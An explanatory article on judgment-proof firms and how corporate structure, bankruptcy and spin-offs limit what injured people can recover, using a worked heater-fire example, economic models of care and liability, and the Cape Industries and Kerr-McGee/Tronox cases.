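# Judgment-proof firms and corporate restructuring to escape product liability

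## What makes a firm judgment-proof?

A firm is judgment-proof when its assets and insurance together fall short of the damages that courts may order it to pay. Suppose a company makes electric heaters, and their faulty wiring starts fires that do $100 million of harm to people and their homes. The company has $40 million in assets and no insurance. Even if the victims win every lawsuit, they can collect only $40 million in total and must bear the other $60 million themselves.

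The shortfall also matters before any fire starts, because a company that can lose at most $40 million has less reason to spend money preventing $100 million of harm. Economists and lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem. Companies can create it deliberately by structuring themselves so that the unit facing the lawsuits has little to pay with. American courts and legal scholars have argued over that possibility since the asbestos bankruptcies of the 1980s.

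Being judgment-proof is a matter of degree, and it depends on the size of the harm as much as on the firm. *The Judgment-Proof Society* (Gilles 2006) is about individuals, but the same arithmetic applies to firms. Someone with $20,000 can pay in full for $10,000 of harm, but is 80% judgment-proof against a claim of $100,000 and 98% judgment-proof against a claim of $1 million. The heater company is 60% judgment-proof against these fires and would not be judgment-proof at all if they had done $30 million of damage. Even a company worth billions can be judgment-proof if its product can hurt enough people. Insurance also counts, so a company with almost no assets can avoid being judgment-proof by buying a large enough policy.

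### How liability makes a firm count the harm

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. American product liability mixes the two. A person burned by a heater that came from the factory with a faulty connection has to prove the defect, but the maker can be liable even if it was careful. If the claim is about the heater's design or warnings, many courts weigh the costs and benefits of a safer alternative, which is close to a negligence test.

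In theory, both rules lead a firm to take the same level of care. Shavell (2002) explains why in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, using the example of an accident that would cause losses of 100. If the figures are in millions of dollars, they fit the heater fires. The last two columns give the maker's own expected costs under each rule, assuming courts require moderate care.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Maker's cost, strict liability | Maker's cost, negligence |
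|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society because the cost of care and the expected harm then add up to 13, the lowest total. High care would prevent a few more accidents, but it costs 3 more and reduces expected harm by only 2. Under strict liability the maker bears both costs, so it picks moderate care. Under negligence it also picks moderate care, because meeting the standard frees it from liability, while falling short exposes it to expected damages of 15.

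Negligence, unlike strict liability, requires a court to decide how much care the company should have taken, which is difficult when the question is about engineering or research. In Shavell's example, a drug company has a chance to develop a substitute without a harmful side effect, but may not take it if it believes no court will learn of it. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays for the side effect whether or not a court learns of the alternative.

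Customers could do this policing without lawsuits if they knew the risks. In another of Shavell's examples, a careless firm charges 10 for a product that also exposes the buyer to 9 in expected losses, for a full cost of 19. A careful firm charges 12 and leaves the buyer with expected losses of 3, for a full cost of 15, so it takes the careless firm's customers. Buyers probably know enough about hammers and bicycles for this to work. Shavell doubts that they know enough about cars, drugs or machines, and a firm gains nothing from safety that its customers cannot see. Bystanders never chose the product at all. Workers differ from both groups because compensation laws generally bar them from suing their employers, so someone hurt by a material on the job often sues the company that made it.

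All of this supposes that the injurer can pay. Shavell states the assumption in a footnote and drops it two chapters later.

### Why the owners usually do not pay

Once the company's $40 million is gone, limited liability protects its owners from an injured person's remaining claims. Owners, including a parent company, lose no more than they invested. U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, the federal judiciary's guide to reorganization, contrasts stockholders, who risk only the value of their stock, with a sole proprietor, whose house and savings come into the bankruptcy along with the business.

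Limited liability protects a parent corporation just as it protects an individual with a few shares. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), concerned pollution rather than a consumer product. The federal government wanted a parent company, CPC International, to pay for cleaning up waste from a defunct subsidiary's chemical plant. The trial court had held CPC liable largely because it chose the subsidiary's directors and filled its senior posts with CPC officials. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning and held that owning and controlling a subsidiary does not make a parent liable for what the subsidiary does.

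The justices left two ways to hold a parent company liable. One is veil piercing, in which a court orders owners to pay a company's debts despite limited liability. Courts do this when owners misuse the corporate form for wrongful ends, "most notably fraud". The other is to show that the parent itself caused the harm. CPC would be liable as an operator of the plant if its own people had managed the plant's waste, and the justices sent the case back because one CPC agent seemed to have played a conspicuous part in handling the toxic risks. This creates a troubling incentive, because a parent that stays out of the dangerous work is safer from lawsuits than one that supervises it closely.

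Veil piercing is less rare than its narrow grounds suggest, at least among cases that reach a decision. *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, cites two samples of American cases in which courts pierced the veil 35.53% of the time for 1985–1995 and 27.12% of the time for 1996–2005. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, in *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015), pooled the later studies, added cases of their own and found no significant downward trend. These rates cover only disputes in which someone argued for piercing and a judge ruled on it, so they don't measure how often people injured by an underfunded company recover anything from its owners.

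Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil*, examined more than 300 recent decisions in favor of piercing. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or siphoned assets out of the company. If the heater company had a parent that kept honest books, took ordinary dividends and misled nobody, neither ground would apply, even if the company never had enough money to cover a bad fire. Some courts do hold thin funding against the owners, but they usually want another reason to pierce as well.

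### What happens to the claims in bankruptcy

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp* (2017) sets out the two main options that American bankruptcy law gives a business that cannot pay its debts. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes over, sells what the company owns and divides the proceeds among its creditors. In a Chapter 11 reorganization, the existing managers usually stay in charge, and the company often keeps trading while it negotiates a plan with its creditors for dividing up its value. The case for reorganizing is that a working business may be worth more than its parts. If the heater company still makes a profit, its victims may collect more from several years of earnings than from an auction of its machines.

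Filing under either chapter triggers the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits and debt collection against the company. The stay takes effect without a judge's order and binds even people who have not heard of the filing. A family suing the company must pause its case even if the trial is a week away. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), the stay generally lasts until the case closes or is dismissed, or the company receives a discharge. A judge can lift it earlier for good cause.

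People usually defend the stay because it gives the company a breathing spell. It also protects creditors from one another, which is important when the company has $100 million of claims against it and $40 million of assets. Without a stay, the first few families to win in court could take all the assets and leave nothing for the rest.

Bankruptcy law then ranks the claims. Secured creditors, whose loans are backed by particular assets, come first and take the proceeds of those assets. Certain wage and tax claims follow, then general unsecured creditors, and finally shareholders. Injured people are ordinarily general unsecured creditors, like unpaid suppliers. In a liquidation, a lower rank gets nothing until the rank above it has been paid in full, and creditors of the same rank share in proportion to what the company owes them.

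Debt can greatly reduce what injured people recover. Say the heater company owes a bank $25 million, secured on its factories, and owes its suppliers $5 million. After the bank takes its $25 million, $15 million is left for $105 million of claims, or about 14 cents on the dollar before bankruptcy costs. The injured people get roughly $14 million, whereas a company without debts would have paid them $40 million. The bank chose to lend and got security and interest for the risk it took, but the people whose houses burned down had no chance to negotiate.

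A company can also take on such debt for its owners' benefit. In *Jevic*, the U.S. Supreme Court describes a buyer who acquires a company for $50 million, using $10 million of its own money and $40 million from a lender, and then pledges the company's assets to that lender. The old shareholders receive the cash, and the lender now outranks the company's other creditors. When these deals fail, creditors often sue to undo them as fraudulent transfers, either because the purpose was to defeat the creditors' claims or because an insolvent company received too little in return.

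Whether the unpaid balance survives bankruptcy depends on the chapter. A discharge is a legal release from debts, and a company liquidated under Chapter 7 does not get one. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress wanted to stop owners from liquidating a corporation and then restarting it free of its debts. The heater victims' unpaid claims therefore survive Chapter 7, but only against a company with no assets, which its owners will normally dissolve. In a Chapter 11 reorganization, the judge's approval of the plan discharges the company's earlier debts, and the business continues.

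Creditors whose rights the reorganization plan would reduce vote on it in classes. A class accepts if those in favor hold at least two-thirds of the claims by value and more than half by number. The plan must also give dissenters at least what they would have received in a liquidation. But only the company may propose a plan during the first 120 days, according to U.S. Courts, and a judge can extend that period to as long as 18 months.

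### Why delayed harm is the hardest case

A latent hazard, unlike a fire, causes injuries that appear years or decades after exposure. Asbestos fibers, for example, can cause cancer long after a worker breathes them in. Latent hazards often produce mass torts, which are injury claims by very many people over the same product or exposure, because a manufacturer can sell the product for decades before doctors recognize the first cases. By then the damages are very large, and the company has had a long time to spend, distribute or move the money it earned.

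Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, distinguish two ways limited liability protects a firm's owners. First, at any given time, their exposure is limited to the firm's assets. Second, only harm that has already occurred supports a claim, so today's assets are safe from claims for injuries that will appear in twenty years. Owners who foresee those injuries can withdraw the profits, or sell the assets and close the firm.

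In Mason and Swanson's model, owners invest at the first of three dates. At the second, they collect the firm's output and decide how much to spend on precautions, how much equipment to sell and how much to pay themselves. Harm may occur at the third date, and is less likely if they spent more on precautions. If the damages exceed everything the firm then holds, the owners receive nothing but owe nothing more. They therefore compare what they expect from staying in business with what they can take out at the second date. Under some conditions they gain more by taking everything out, which Mason and Swanson call looting. In their simulations, looting is most tempting when additional capital adds little output, much of the capital is sunk and precautions do little to prevent harm.

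That establishes a motive but is little evidence of how many firms act on it. Mason and Swanson's real-world examples are abandoned American waste sites, with an estimated clean-up cost of $100 billion, and the collapse of American savings and loan associations. Neither involves consumer products. The model also assumes that managers always act in shareholders' interests. The legal scholar Mark Roe, whose work Mason and Swanson discuss, expected early liquidation to be uncommon because of the way managers run modern corporations. This is plausible, since managers who close a healthy company lose their own jobs.

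Creditors can sometimes recover money that left the company before it failed, but the time limits are short compared with the time a latent disease takes to appear. Federal bankruptcy law generally covers payments that unfairly favored one creditor if they were made within 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or within a year if that creditor was an insider such as a director. The periods for fraudulent transfers are longer, but usually still years rather than decades. Someone who falls ill in 1990 cannot recover a dividend that shareholders received in 1965.

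### Small firms, shrunken firms and solvent firms

Three different situations tend to go under the name of the judgment-proof problem, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Some firms are judgment-proof simply because they are small. A family business that hauls chemicals in two trucks can cause far more damage than it could ever pay for, even if nobody set it up to avoid liability. It has no hidden money for a court to find, so unless insurance covers the difference, victims are not fully compensated.

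Other firms are small on purpose. For example, a parent may put its riskiest product line into a thinly funded subsidiary or separate it into a new company, while the valuable assets stay elsewhere. The money exists, so the legal fight is over whether injured people can reach it through veil piercing or by undoing a transfer. Motive is difficult to judge from outside because companies also set up subsidiaries for tax, financing and ordinary management reasons. A count of small firms in a dangerous industry will include both family haulers and deliberately underfunded subsidiaries.

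A solvent company can also use bankruptcy to limit what it pays, though it is not judgment-proof in the sense defined above, because it could pay its claims in full. American law allows solvent companies to file under Chapter 11, and filing brings the stay and the prospect of a discharge. In the maneuver lawyers call the Texas two-step, a company divides itself and sends only the part holding the injury claims into bankruptcy.

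The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki predicted in 1996 that large corporations would increasingly escape liability. According to Gilles, the methods he had in mind were selling income-producing assets to investors, manipulating subsidiaries and filing for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Other scholars disputed his prediction. Asset sales and subsidiaries work by leaving too little money for claimants to collect. A solvent company that files for bankruptcy still has the money, and the dispute is over whether juries or a bankruptcy plan will decide how much of it the injured people get.

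## Why does liability deter less when a firm cannot pay?

Summers, in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), and Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), found that a judgment-proof firm takes too little care because there is a cap on what it can lose. Shavell added that such a firm also does too much of the dangerous activity.

In this kind of model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x. Spending more lowers the chance of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, write the firm's problem as choosing x to minimize

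x + p(x)L

Here L is the amount the firm pays after an accident, which is the smaller of the harm, D, and the firm's assets, A. The accident always costs society D, because somebody bears any harm the firm doesn't pay for.

The firm keeps adding care as long as another dollar of it cuts expected damages by more than a dollar. In symbols, it stops where −p′(x)L = 1, and −p′(x) is the fall in the chance of an accident per extra dollar of care. If fires would cost the heater company the full $100 million, it stops when another $1 million of care lowers the chance of fire by only one percentage point. With $40 million in assets, it stops when another $1 million lowers the chance by only 2.5 points. The company takes the most effective measures first, so it reaches the 2.5-point mark earlier and skips measures that would lower the chance by between 1 and 2.5 points per $1 million. If its assets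 are small enough, it takes no care at all.

The same cap distorts the decision whether to sell the product at all. Society gains from the heaters only if they are worth more than their full cost, x + p(x)D. The company compares its profit with a smaller amount, x + p(x)A, so it goes ahead with some activities that do more harm than good. In Shavell's illustration, an electric utility with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility cannot lose more than $100 million.

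### A heater company with $40 million

Suppose there is a 10% chance that heater fires will cause $100 million in harm in a given year, and $3 million of better wiring would cut that chance to 5%. The wiring is worth buying because it reduces expected harm by $5 million, which lowers the combined expected cost of fires and wiring from $10 million to $8 million.

Under strict liability, a company with assets of A expects to pay 0.10A without the wiring and $3 million + 0.05A with it, so installing the wiring saves money only if A exceeds $60 million. The company with $40 million in assets expects to pay $4 million without the wiring and $5 million with it, so it doesn't install it.

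Suppose courts applying a negligence rule treat the better wiring as the care the law requires. A company that installs it then owes nothing for the fires that still happen, so its total cost is $3 million. That is less than 0.10A for any company with more than $30 million, including this one.

Suppose the heaters bring in a gross profit of $7 million, before care and damages, and have no other value to society. Nobody should sell them, because they cost at least $8 million. But under strict liability the $40 million company expects to pay only $4 million, so it sells badly wired heaters and expects to keep $3 million. The table shows what companies of different sizes would do, with society's expected loss in brackets.

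| Company's assets | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Sells without care ($3 million) | Sells without care ($3 million) |
| $40 million | Sells without care ($3 million) | Sells with care ($1 million) |
| $70 million | Sells with care ($1 million) | Sells with care ($1 million) |
| $100 million or more | Does not sell (none) | Sells with care ($1 million) |

Strict liability works best on rich companies. It leads them to stop selling the heaters, whereas under negligence a careful company pays nothing for the fires its heaters cause and keeps selling them. Negligence works better for companies with between $30 million and $60 million because it at least leads them to install the wiring. Neither rule leads the $20 million company to take care.

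Companies with even fewer assets may face no lawsuits at all. When Miceli and Segerson add the cost of a trial to the model, victims do not sue a firm whose assets are smaller than the two sides' combined legal costs, so the firm takes no precautions.

### What a parent gains from a small subsidiary

By the same arithmetic, a rich parent gains from moving the heaters into a subsidiary. If the parent sells them itself under strict liability, it installs the wiring and expects to pay $3 million for care and $5 million in damages, or $8 million in total. If it sells them through a subsidiary with $40 million, and courts respect limited liability, the expected cost falls to $4 million.

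The owners gain $4 million, but the people at risk from the fires lose $6 million. Before the move they could expect full compensation, and now they face a 10% chance of a $60 million shortfall. The $2 million difference is waste, because nobody spends $3 million on wiring that would have prevented $5 million of harm. With a gross profit of $7 million, the parent would not have sold the heaters itself, because it would have lost money, but the subsidiary can sell them at a profit.

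Under negligence, this move gains the parent nothing, because a subsidiary with $40 million would still find it cheaper to install the wiring. To gain, the parent would have to leave it with less than $30 million, for instance by having it borrow against its factories and hand over the cash. A subsidiary with $10 million would skip the wiring and expect to pay $1 million, compared with $3 million for the parent. Restructuring can therefore still pay off under negligence, but the parent must first strip more assets from the subsidiary.

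### How far negligence solves the problem

Negligence has the advantage, according to Shavell, because taking the required care removes liability entirely, while under strict liability the same care only makes it less likely. That care lowers the heater company's chance of losing $40 million from 10% to zero under negligence, but only to 5% under strict liability.

The advantage of negligence over strict liability depends partly on the fact that courts often cannot tell which fires carelessness caused. Half of a careless company's expected fires would have happened even with the better wiring. If courts could identify those fires and awarded damages only for the rest, carelessness would add just a 5% chance of paying damages. The company would then install the wiring only if it had more than $60 million, as under strict liability. Selling badly wired heaters would also cost the $40 million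 company only $2 million in expected damages rather than $4 million, so it would have even more reason to sell them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2008), in *Disappearing Defendants versus Judgment-Proof Injurers*, find that negligence with a causation requirement can leave society worse off than strict liability.

A standard of care suited to rich companies may be useless for poor ones. The $20 million company expects to lose $2 million if it ignores the standard, so it will not pay $3 million to comply. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, show that a court can get such a firm to take more care by lowering the standard. Suppose a simpler fix costs $1.5 million and cuts the chance of fires from 10% to 7%. If courts accept that fix as sufficient, the company will pay for it to avoid $2 million in expected damages, and the total cost to society will drop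 from $10 million to $8.5 million.

Ganuza and Gomez take the firm's assets as given, but a parent that can choose how much money to put into its subsidiary would get an easier legal standard by putting in less. The easier standard therefore suits a family business better than a company that someone has made small on purpose.

Voluntary insurance could in principle correct both how much care firms take and how much risky activity they undertake, but firms that cannot pay have little reason to buy it. If an insurer could check the wiring, a fair premium for $100 million of cover would be $5 million. The premium and the wiring together would cost the $40 million company $8 million, compared with $4 million if it stayed uninsured and did nothing. Most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

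Shavell finds that a risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about average outcomes, never buys liability insurance when its assets are smaller than the harm. Risk-averse injurers would pay extra to avoid a gamble. Under strict liability, if the insurer can observe how much care they take, they buy full insurance when their assets exceed a critical level and none when their assets are below it. Injurers with the fewest assets are therefore the least likely to be insured, although their victims most need them to be, which is one reason governments sometimes make liability insurance compulsory.

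### When spending on care reduces what victims can collect

Shavell's model treats care as effort, such as a driver's attention, which doesn't reduce the injurer's assets. But a manufacturer has to spend money on care. If a heater company with $40 million spends $3 million on wiring, victims can collect only $37 million after a fire.

Care then becomes slightly cheaper for the firm. There is a 5% chance that fires happen despite the wiring and victims take everything, in which case the firm would have lost the $3 million anyway, so the wiring effectively costs its owners $2.85 million. With the wiring, the firm's expected cost under strict liability is $3 million + 0.05(A − $3 million), and the wiring becomes worthwhile at $57 million in assets instead of $60 million. Under negligence the threshold stays at $30 million, because a firm that meets the standard pays no damages.

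The economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that this discount can lead some firms to take too much care. Suppose the heater company has already installed the wiring and could spend another $1 million to cut the chance of fires from 5% to 4.02%. That would prevent only $980,000 of expected harm, a net loss of $20,000. Yet a company that started with $102 million would spend the money. It has $99 million left after paying for the wiring, so the extra measure lowers its expected damages by about $970,000, while the discount reduces the measure's cost to about $960,000.

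Judging by these numbers, the effect may not matter much. The overspending wastes $20,000, and only companies with roughly $101 million to $103.5 million in assets would do it. The discount equals the chance of an accident, so a firm takes excessive care only when accidents are fairly likely and it can almost pay for them. A firm that can pay only a small part of the harm still takes too little care.

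Van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, found that even in theory, firms take excessive care only under quite specific assumptions, and that even then the effect is likely to be too small to matter in practice. They also proposed a model in which care costs money but firms never take too much of it.

In *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) had already questioned why the company would leave spare cash where victims can reach it. Owners who expect that an accident would bankrupt the firm do better to pay the cash out as dividends at once. Every dollar the firm spends on wiring then leaves a dollar less for shareholders, so the discount disappears and the threshold returns to $60 million. The argument covers firms financed entirely by shareholders, and real companies keep some cash for repairs and investment.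 It is still a problem for Beard's result, because owners shrewd enough to exploit the discount should also see that they would gain more from dividends.

The size of the discount also depends on how often the firm reconsiders its safety spending. A 5% chance of fire in a year is about 0.4% in a month, so if the company decides monthly, the discount on each month's care is about 0.4% rather than 5%. In the model of van 't Veld and colleagues, the excessive care disappears when owners can adjust their spending continuously.

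Which liability rule works better may depend on whether care takes effort or money. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) finds that a risk-averse injurer takes more care under negligence when care is effort, but that both risk-averse people and corporations take more under strict liability when care costs money. Miceli and Segerson rank the rules differently. In the version of their model where care costs money, negligence produces the right level of care over a wider range of assets, while strict liability produces too little from poor firms and too much from some richer ones. The heater example is consistent with their ranking, since the thresholds are $30 million under negligence and $57 million under strict liability.

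Firms have even less incentive to make fires less destructive than to make them less likely. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, show that firms never take too much care to reduce the size of the harm and often take none. Suppose that instead of rewiring, the company could spend $2 million on fire-resistant casings that halve the harm from $100 million to $50 million. With a 10% chance of fire, the casings would reduce expected harm by $5 million. But they would save the $40 million company nothing, because either fire would bankrupt it.

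Even a company with $60 million would skip the casings, although it could pay for a $50 million fire in full. It expects to lose $6 million without them and $7 million with them. The casings save a company money only if it has more than $70 million. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that a firm that can buy both kinds of protection may give up on limiting the damage and spend more than it should on preventing accidents, which makes its accidents rarer but far worse than they need to be.

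### How liability can favor small firms

The arguments above take firm size as given. In the 1997 model by van 't Veld and colleagues, firms of different sizes compete, and a government imposes strict liability on an industry that previously had none. If large firms have no cost advantage in production or safety, only the smallest firms survive.

Suppose every heater factory is worth $40 million and carries the risks described above. A company with ten factories has $400 million, so it can pay for a fire in full. It installs the wiring, and the wiring and expected damages together cost it $8 million per factory. A company with a single factory skips the wiring and expects to lose only $4 million. It can therefore charge less than the large company, and it eventually takes the large company's customers.

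Ordinary competition favors the small companies even if none of them is trying to escape liability. Van 't Veld and colleagues therefore suggest that competition, as well as large companies shedding dangerous work, may explain the small-firm entry that Ringleb and Wiggins reported in 1990.

The shift to small companies can make liability do more harm than good. Suppose large companies can make heaters for $3 million less per factory than small ones. Before liability, no company installs the better wiring, and the large companies win on price. Liability then costs a large company $8 million per factory and a small one $4 million. That $4 million difference exceeds the large companies' advantage, so the small companies take over, and they don't install the wiring either. There are as many fires per factory as before, and making the heaters costs $3 million more per factory. The only benefit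 is that higher prices reduce sales of a dangerous product, and this benefit is small if customers buy almost as many heaters as before.

There is a condition that rules this out, and it concerns economies of scale in preventing accidents. Let k be the size of the firm and q its accident rate per unit of output. With safety spending per unit held constant, the condition is

(∂q/∂k)(k/q) ≤ −1

The accident rate per unit must fall at least in proportion to the firm's growth, so a company with ten factories must have no more fires in total than a company with one. If a single factory without the wiring has a 10% chance of fire, each of the ten must have a chance of 1% or less.

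A $100 million fire would then cost the large company $1 million per factory in expectation, compared with $4 million for the small one. A $400 million fire would wipe out the large company and cost it $4 million per factory, the same as the small one. The large company therefore does at least as well as the small one whatever the size of the fire. Liability pushes the industry toward larger firms, and van 't Veld and colleagues prove that this improves welfare as long as the industry stays competitive.

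They call this the "no regret" condition because the gain survives even if accidents turn out to be bigger than expected. Liability can still do good if the condition fails. With $100 million fires, the ten-factory company would already keep up with its small rivals if its risk were 4% per factory. But a modest increase in the size of accidents could then let firms that cannot pay for them take over the industry.

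Testing the condition directly requires data on safety spending, which van 't Veld and colleagues could not find. They used workplace injuries instead, which are at best a rough guide to product accidents. In 1994, American construction establishments with up to 10 workers had 7.6 nonfatal injuries per 100 full-time workers. The rate was 14.4 in those with 50 to 249 workers and 4.3 in those with 1,000 or more. The largest establishments had at least 100 times as many workers as the smallest, but their injury rate was only about 43% lower.

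The figures that come closest to meeting the condition are older data from the primary metals industry, where plants with 50 to 99 workers had almost 20 times the injury rate of plants with 2,500 or more. The condition would require a factor of at least 25. Van 't Veld and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, because large plants may achieve their lower injury rates while spending less per worker on safety. That is possible, but it would have to be true on a large scale, and the condition looks too demanding for most industries.

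Protecting large firms from competition makes them worth more, so they have more to lose and take more care. This does not solve the problem either, because in the model a firm with market power always takes too little care or charges more than the socially best price. Owners will pay for an accident only if the firm is worth more to them than the damages, and a small firm is worth that much only if it charges too much.

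### Who should pay when a firm's agents cannot?

A company often relies on someone else for safety, such as a contractor who tests its wiring. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, asks how a regulator should divide a penalty between the two. Earlier economists argued that the division makes no difference, because the company and the contractor can undo it in their contract. If the regulator fines the contractor, for example, the contractor will demand higher pay for the job. That argument assumes the contract always leaves the contractor with enough money to pay the fine.

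Pommey models a company that hires a contractor whose care neither the company nor the regulator can observe. After an accident, the regulator imposes a total penalty of F and charges the contractor a share α. The contractor may not have enough money to pay its share, so the two together expect to pay (1 − α)F plus whatever the regulator can collect from the contractor. Increasing the contractor's share lowers this expected total, which gives the company less reason to reward the contractor for avoiding accidents.

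If a company and its contractor face a $100 million penalty and the contractor has only $10 million, splitting the penalty equally collects $60 million. Charging the company alone collects $100 million, provided the company has it. Pommey concludes that a regulator who wants to minimize accidents should charge the principal (here, the company) for the full harm and the agent (the contractor) nothing. Limited liability usually has the opposite effect on a parent and its subsidiary, because it leaves the claims with the subsidiary, which has less money.

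The rule has exceptions. If the full penalty would make the business unprofitable, the company will not operate, so a regulator who values the product must accept a lower expected penalty. If the company cannot pay the full penalty either, the contractor's money becomes useful again. And when the contractor has more bargaining power than the company, charging the company the full penalty can lead to more care than is worth its cost.

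The answer also changes when two partners share the work of preventing accidents and either might be unable to pay. If the regulator puts most of the penalty on one partner, they can agree that the other will keep the profits after an accident. A nearly equal split exposes the money to the penalty whichever partner holds it. If care costs both partners the same, Pommey's formula sets the first partner's share of the penalty at one half, plus the difference between the partners' expected wealth divided by twice the harm. For $100 million of harm and partners with expected wealth of $30 million and $10 million, the richer one should face 60% of the penalty.

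## How do companies keep assets out of reach of injury claims?

Mark Roe's 1986 article *Corporate Strategic Reaction to Mass Tort* listed what managers might do when they expect injury claims larger than their company can pay. They can liquidate the company, strip out its assets while it keeps operating, or separate valuable businesses from the claims through subsidiaries and spin-offs. Companies can achieve the same effect by selling the business, borrowing against its assets, dividing the company under Texas law, or hiring outside firms for dangerous work, as some oil companies have done.

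In each case, property ends up where injured people cannot easily reach it, and they can sue only a poorer company. Which legal doctrine might help them depends on how the property got there.

### Paying the money out

Suppose the heater company discovers its faulty wiring before anyone sues. If it pays its $40 million to its shareholders and closes, the victims can sue only an empty company. Asset stripping works the same way, except that the company pays out most of its money and stays in business with the rest.

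Creditors' main remedy is fraudulent transfer law, which lets them recover assets that a company moved with intent to hinder, delay or defraud them. Managers rarely admit to that intent, so judges infer it from circumstances such as secrecy, a transfer to insiders or a threatened lawsuit. Even without proof of intent, creditors can recover a transfer made for less than reasonably equivalent value if the company was already insolvent, or if the transfer left it insolvent or with too little capital to run its business.

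A dividend always fails the test of equivalent value, because the company gets nothing in return. The dispute is then about solvency, which depends on claims that nobody has brought yet. Say the heater company pays out $20 million and keeps $20 million. If a judge later decides that it should have expected $100 million in claims, it was insolvent and the shareholders must return the money. If $10 million was a reasonable estimate at the time, the shareholders keep the money. Relying on estimates made at the time favors shareholders when the hazard is latent, because early estimates can be far too low.

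Under federal bankruptcy law, a trustee can challenge transfers made up to two years before the filing, and can usually use state law to go back four years. Victims of a company that dissolves without going bankrupt face similar time limits. In Delaware, they generally have three years after the dissolution to sue.

### Subsidiaries

A parent company can keep assets out of reach by putting little money into a subsidiary from the start, rather than taking it out later. Che and Spier (2005), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s. A medallion, the permit to run a cab, was worth about $275,000. Owners of large fleets divided them among many small companies with two or three medallions each, so an injured pedestrian could sue only the company that owned the cab that hit them. A man left permanently disabled by a 1992 accident won a $3.2 million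 jury award but settled for $132,000.

Cape Industries, an English asbestos producer, was also protected by being based outside the United States, where it was sued. Its subsidiaries mined asbestos in South Africa and supplied a factory in Owentown, Texas, while another subsidiary, N.A.A.C., marketed the asbestos in America from Illinois. In 1974, 462 people, mainly current and former workers at the factory, began suing Cape and others in Texas. The defendants settled in 1977 for $20 million, of which Cape and its subsidiaries paid just over $5 million.

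Cape then put N.A.A.C. into liquidation. It helped N.A.A.C.'s chief executive set up a new Illinois company, C.P.C., which he owned himself and which did much the same work. When another 206 people sued in Texas, Cape did not defend the case, and in 1983 the judge entered a default judgment of more than $15 million. The claimants had to go to the English courts to collect it from Cape.

English courts would enforce the judgment only if Cape had accepted the Texas court's authority or had been present in the United States. The claimants argued that its marketing companies' presence there counted as Cape's. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Adams and Others v. Cape Industries Plc. and Another* (1990). The judges accepted that Cape had wanted to keep selling asbestos in America while hiding its involvement and reducing the risk of enforceable judgments. But C.P.C. really belonged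 to its chief executive, and N.A.A.C. had run its own business, with its own staff, office and customers. The judges held that a group may use its structure to make sure that liability for its future activities falls on one member rather than another, a right they called "inherent in our corporate law".

The case is limited in what it proves because the claimants had conceded that Cape did nothing unlawful, and the judges noted that nobody said the new arrangements took away existing rights. The claimants would also have lost because the Court of Appeal held that the method of setting damages was contrary to substantial justice. The Texas judge had simply ordered an average award of $75,000, and the claimants' own lawyers had sorted people into bands to produce that average.

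Besides veil piercing, victims can try to show that the parent was itself negligent. In *Chandler v. Cape* (2012), the Court of Appeal held Cape liable to a former employee of one of its British subsidiaries because Cape knew about the asbestos dust and was involved in the subsidiary's health and safety. Like *Bestfoods*, the ruling gives parents an incentive to stay out of their subsidiaries' safety decisions.

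### How Kerr-McGee left its liabilities with Tronox

In a spin-off, the parent gives up all ownership of a subsidiary. Its shareholders then hold shares in two separate companies, only one of which is responsible for the old claims. They can lose their shares in that company and still keep their shares in the other. The best-documented example is the American oil company Kerr-McGee, although the claims against it came from pollution rather than consumer products.

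Kerr-McGee began exploring for oil in 1929 and later mined uranium, treated wood with creosote and produced a rocket-fuel ingredient. By 2005 only two businesses remained. Oil and gas made an operating profit of about $1.8 billion that year, while the white pigment titanium dioxide made $106 million. But the company was still responsible for more than 2,700 polluted sites, was spending over $160 million a year on them, and faced 9,450 pending creosote claims.

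These liabilities also discouraged buyers. Anadarko, another oil company, considered buying Kerr-McGee in 2002 but decided against it. Anadarko's staff concluded that clean-up consumed most of Kerr-McGee's free cash flow and would continue for at least 30 more years.

In *Tronox Incorporated v. Kerr McGee Corporation*, the bankruptcy judge Allan Gropper (2013) traced Kerr-McGee's plan for a separation to 2000. Early in 2001, the investment bank Lehman Brothers advised the company that a spin-off could isolate its oil and gas business from its old environmental liabilities. At the end of 2002, Kerr-McGee moved its oil and gas subsidiaries to a new holding company. The old company, later renamed Tronox, kept the pigment business and the liabilities of every business Kerr-McGee had closed over 75 years.

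Kerr-McGee also invited offers for the pigment business. The chemical company Ineos was willing to bid $1.2 billion without the liabilities but only $300 million with them. Other potential buyers dropped out or asked to exclude some of the liabilities. A spin-off avoided this problem because there was no buyer to object, and Kerr-McGee could set the terms for both sides.

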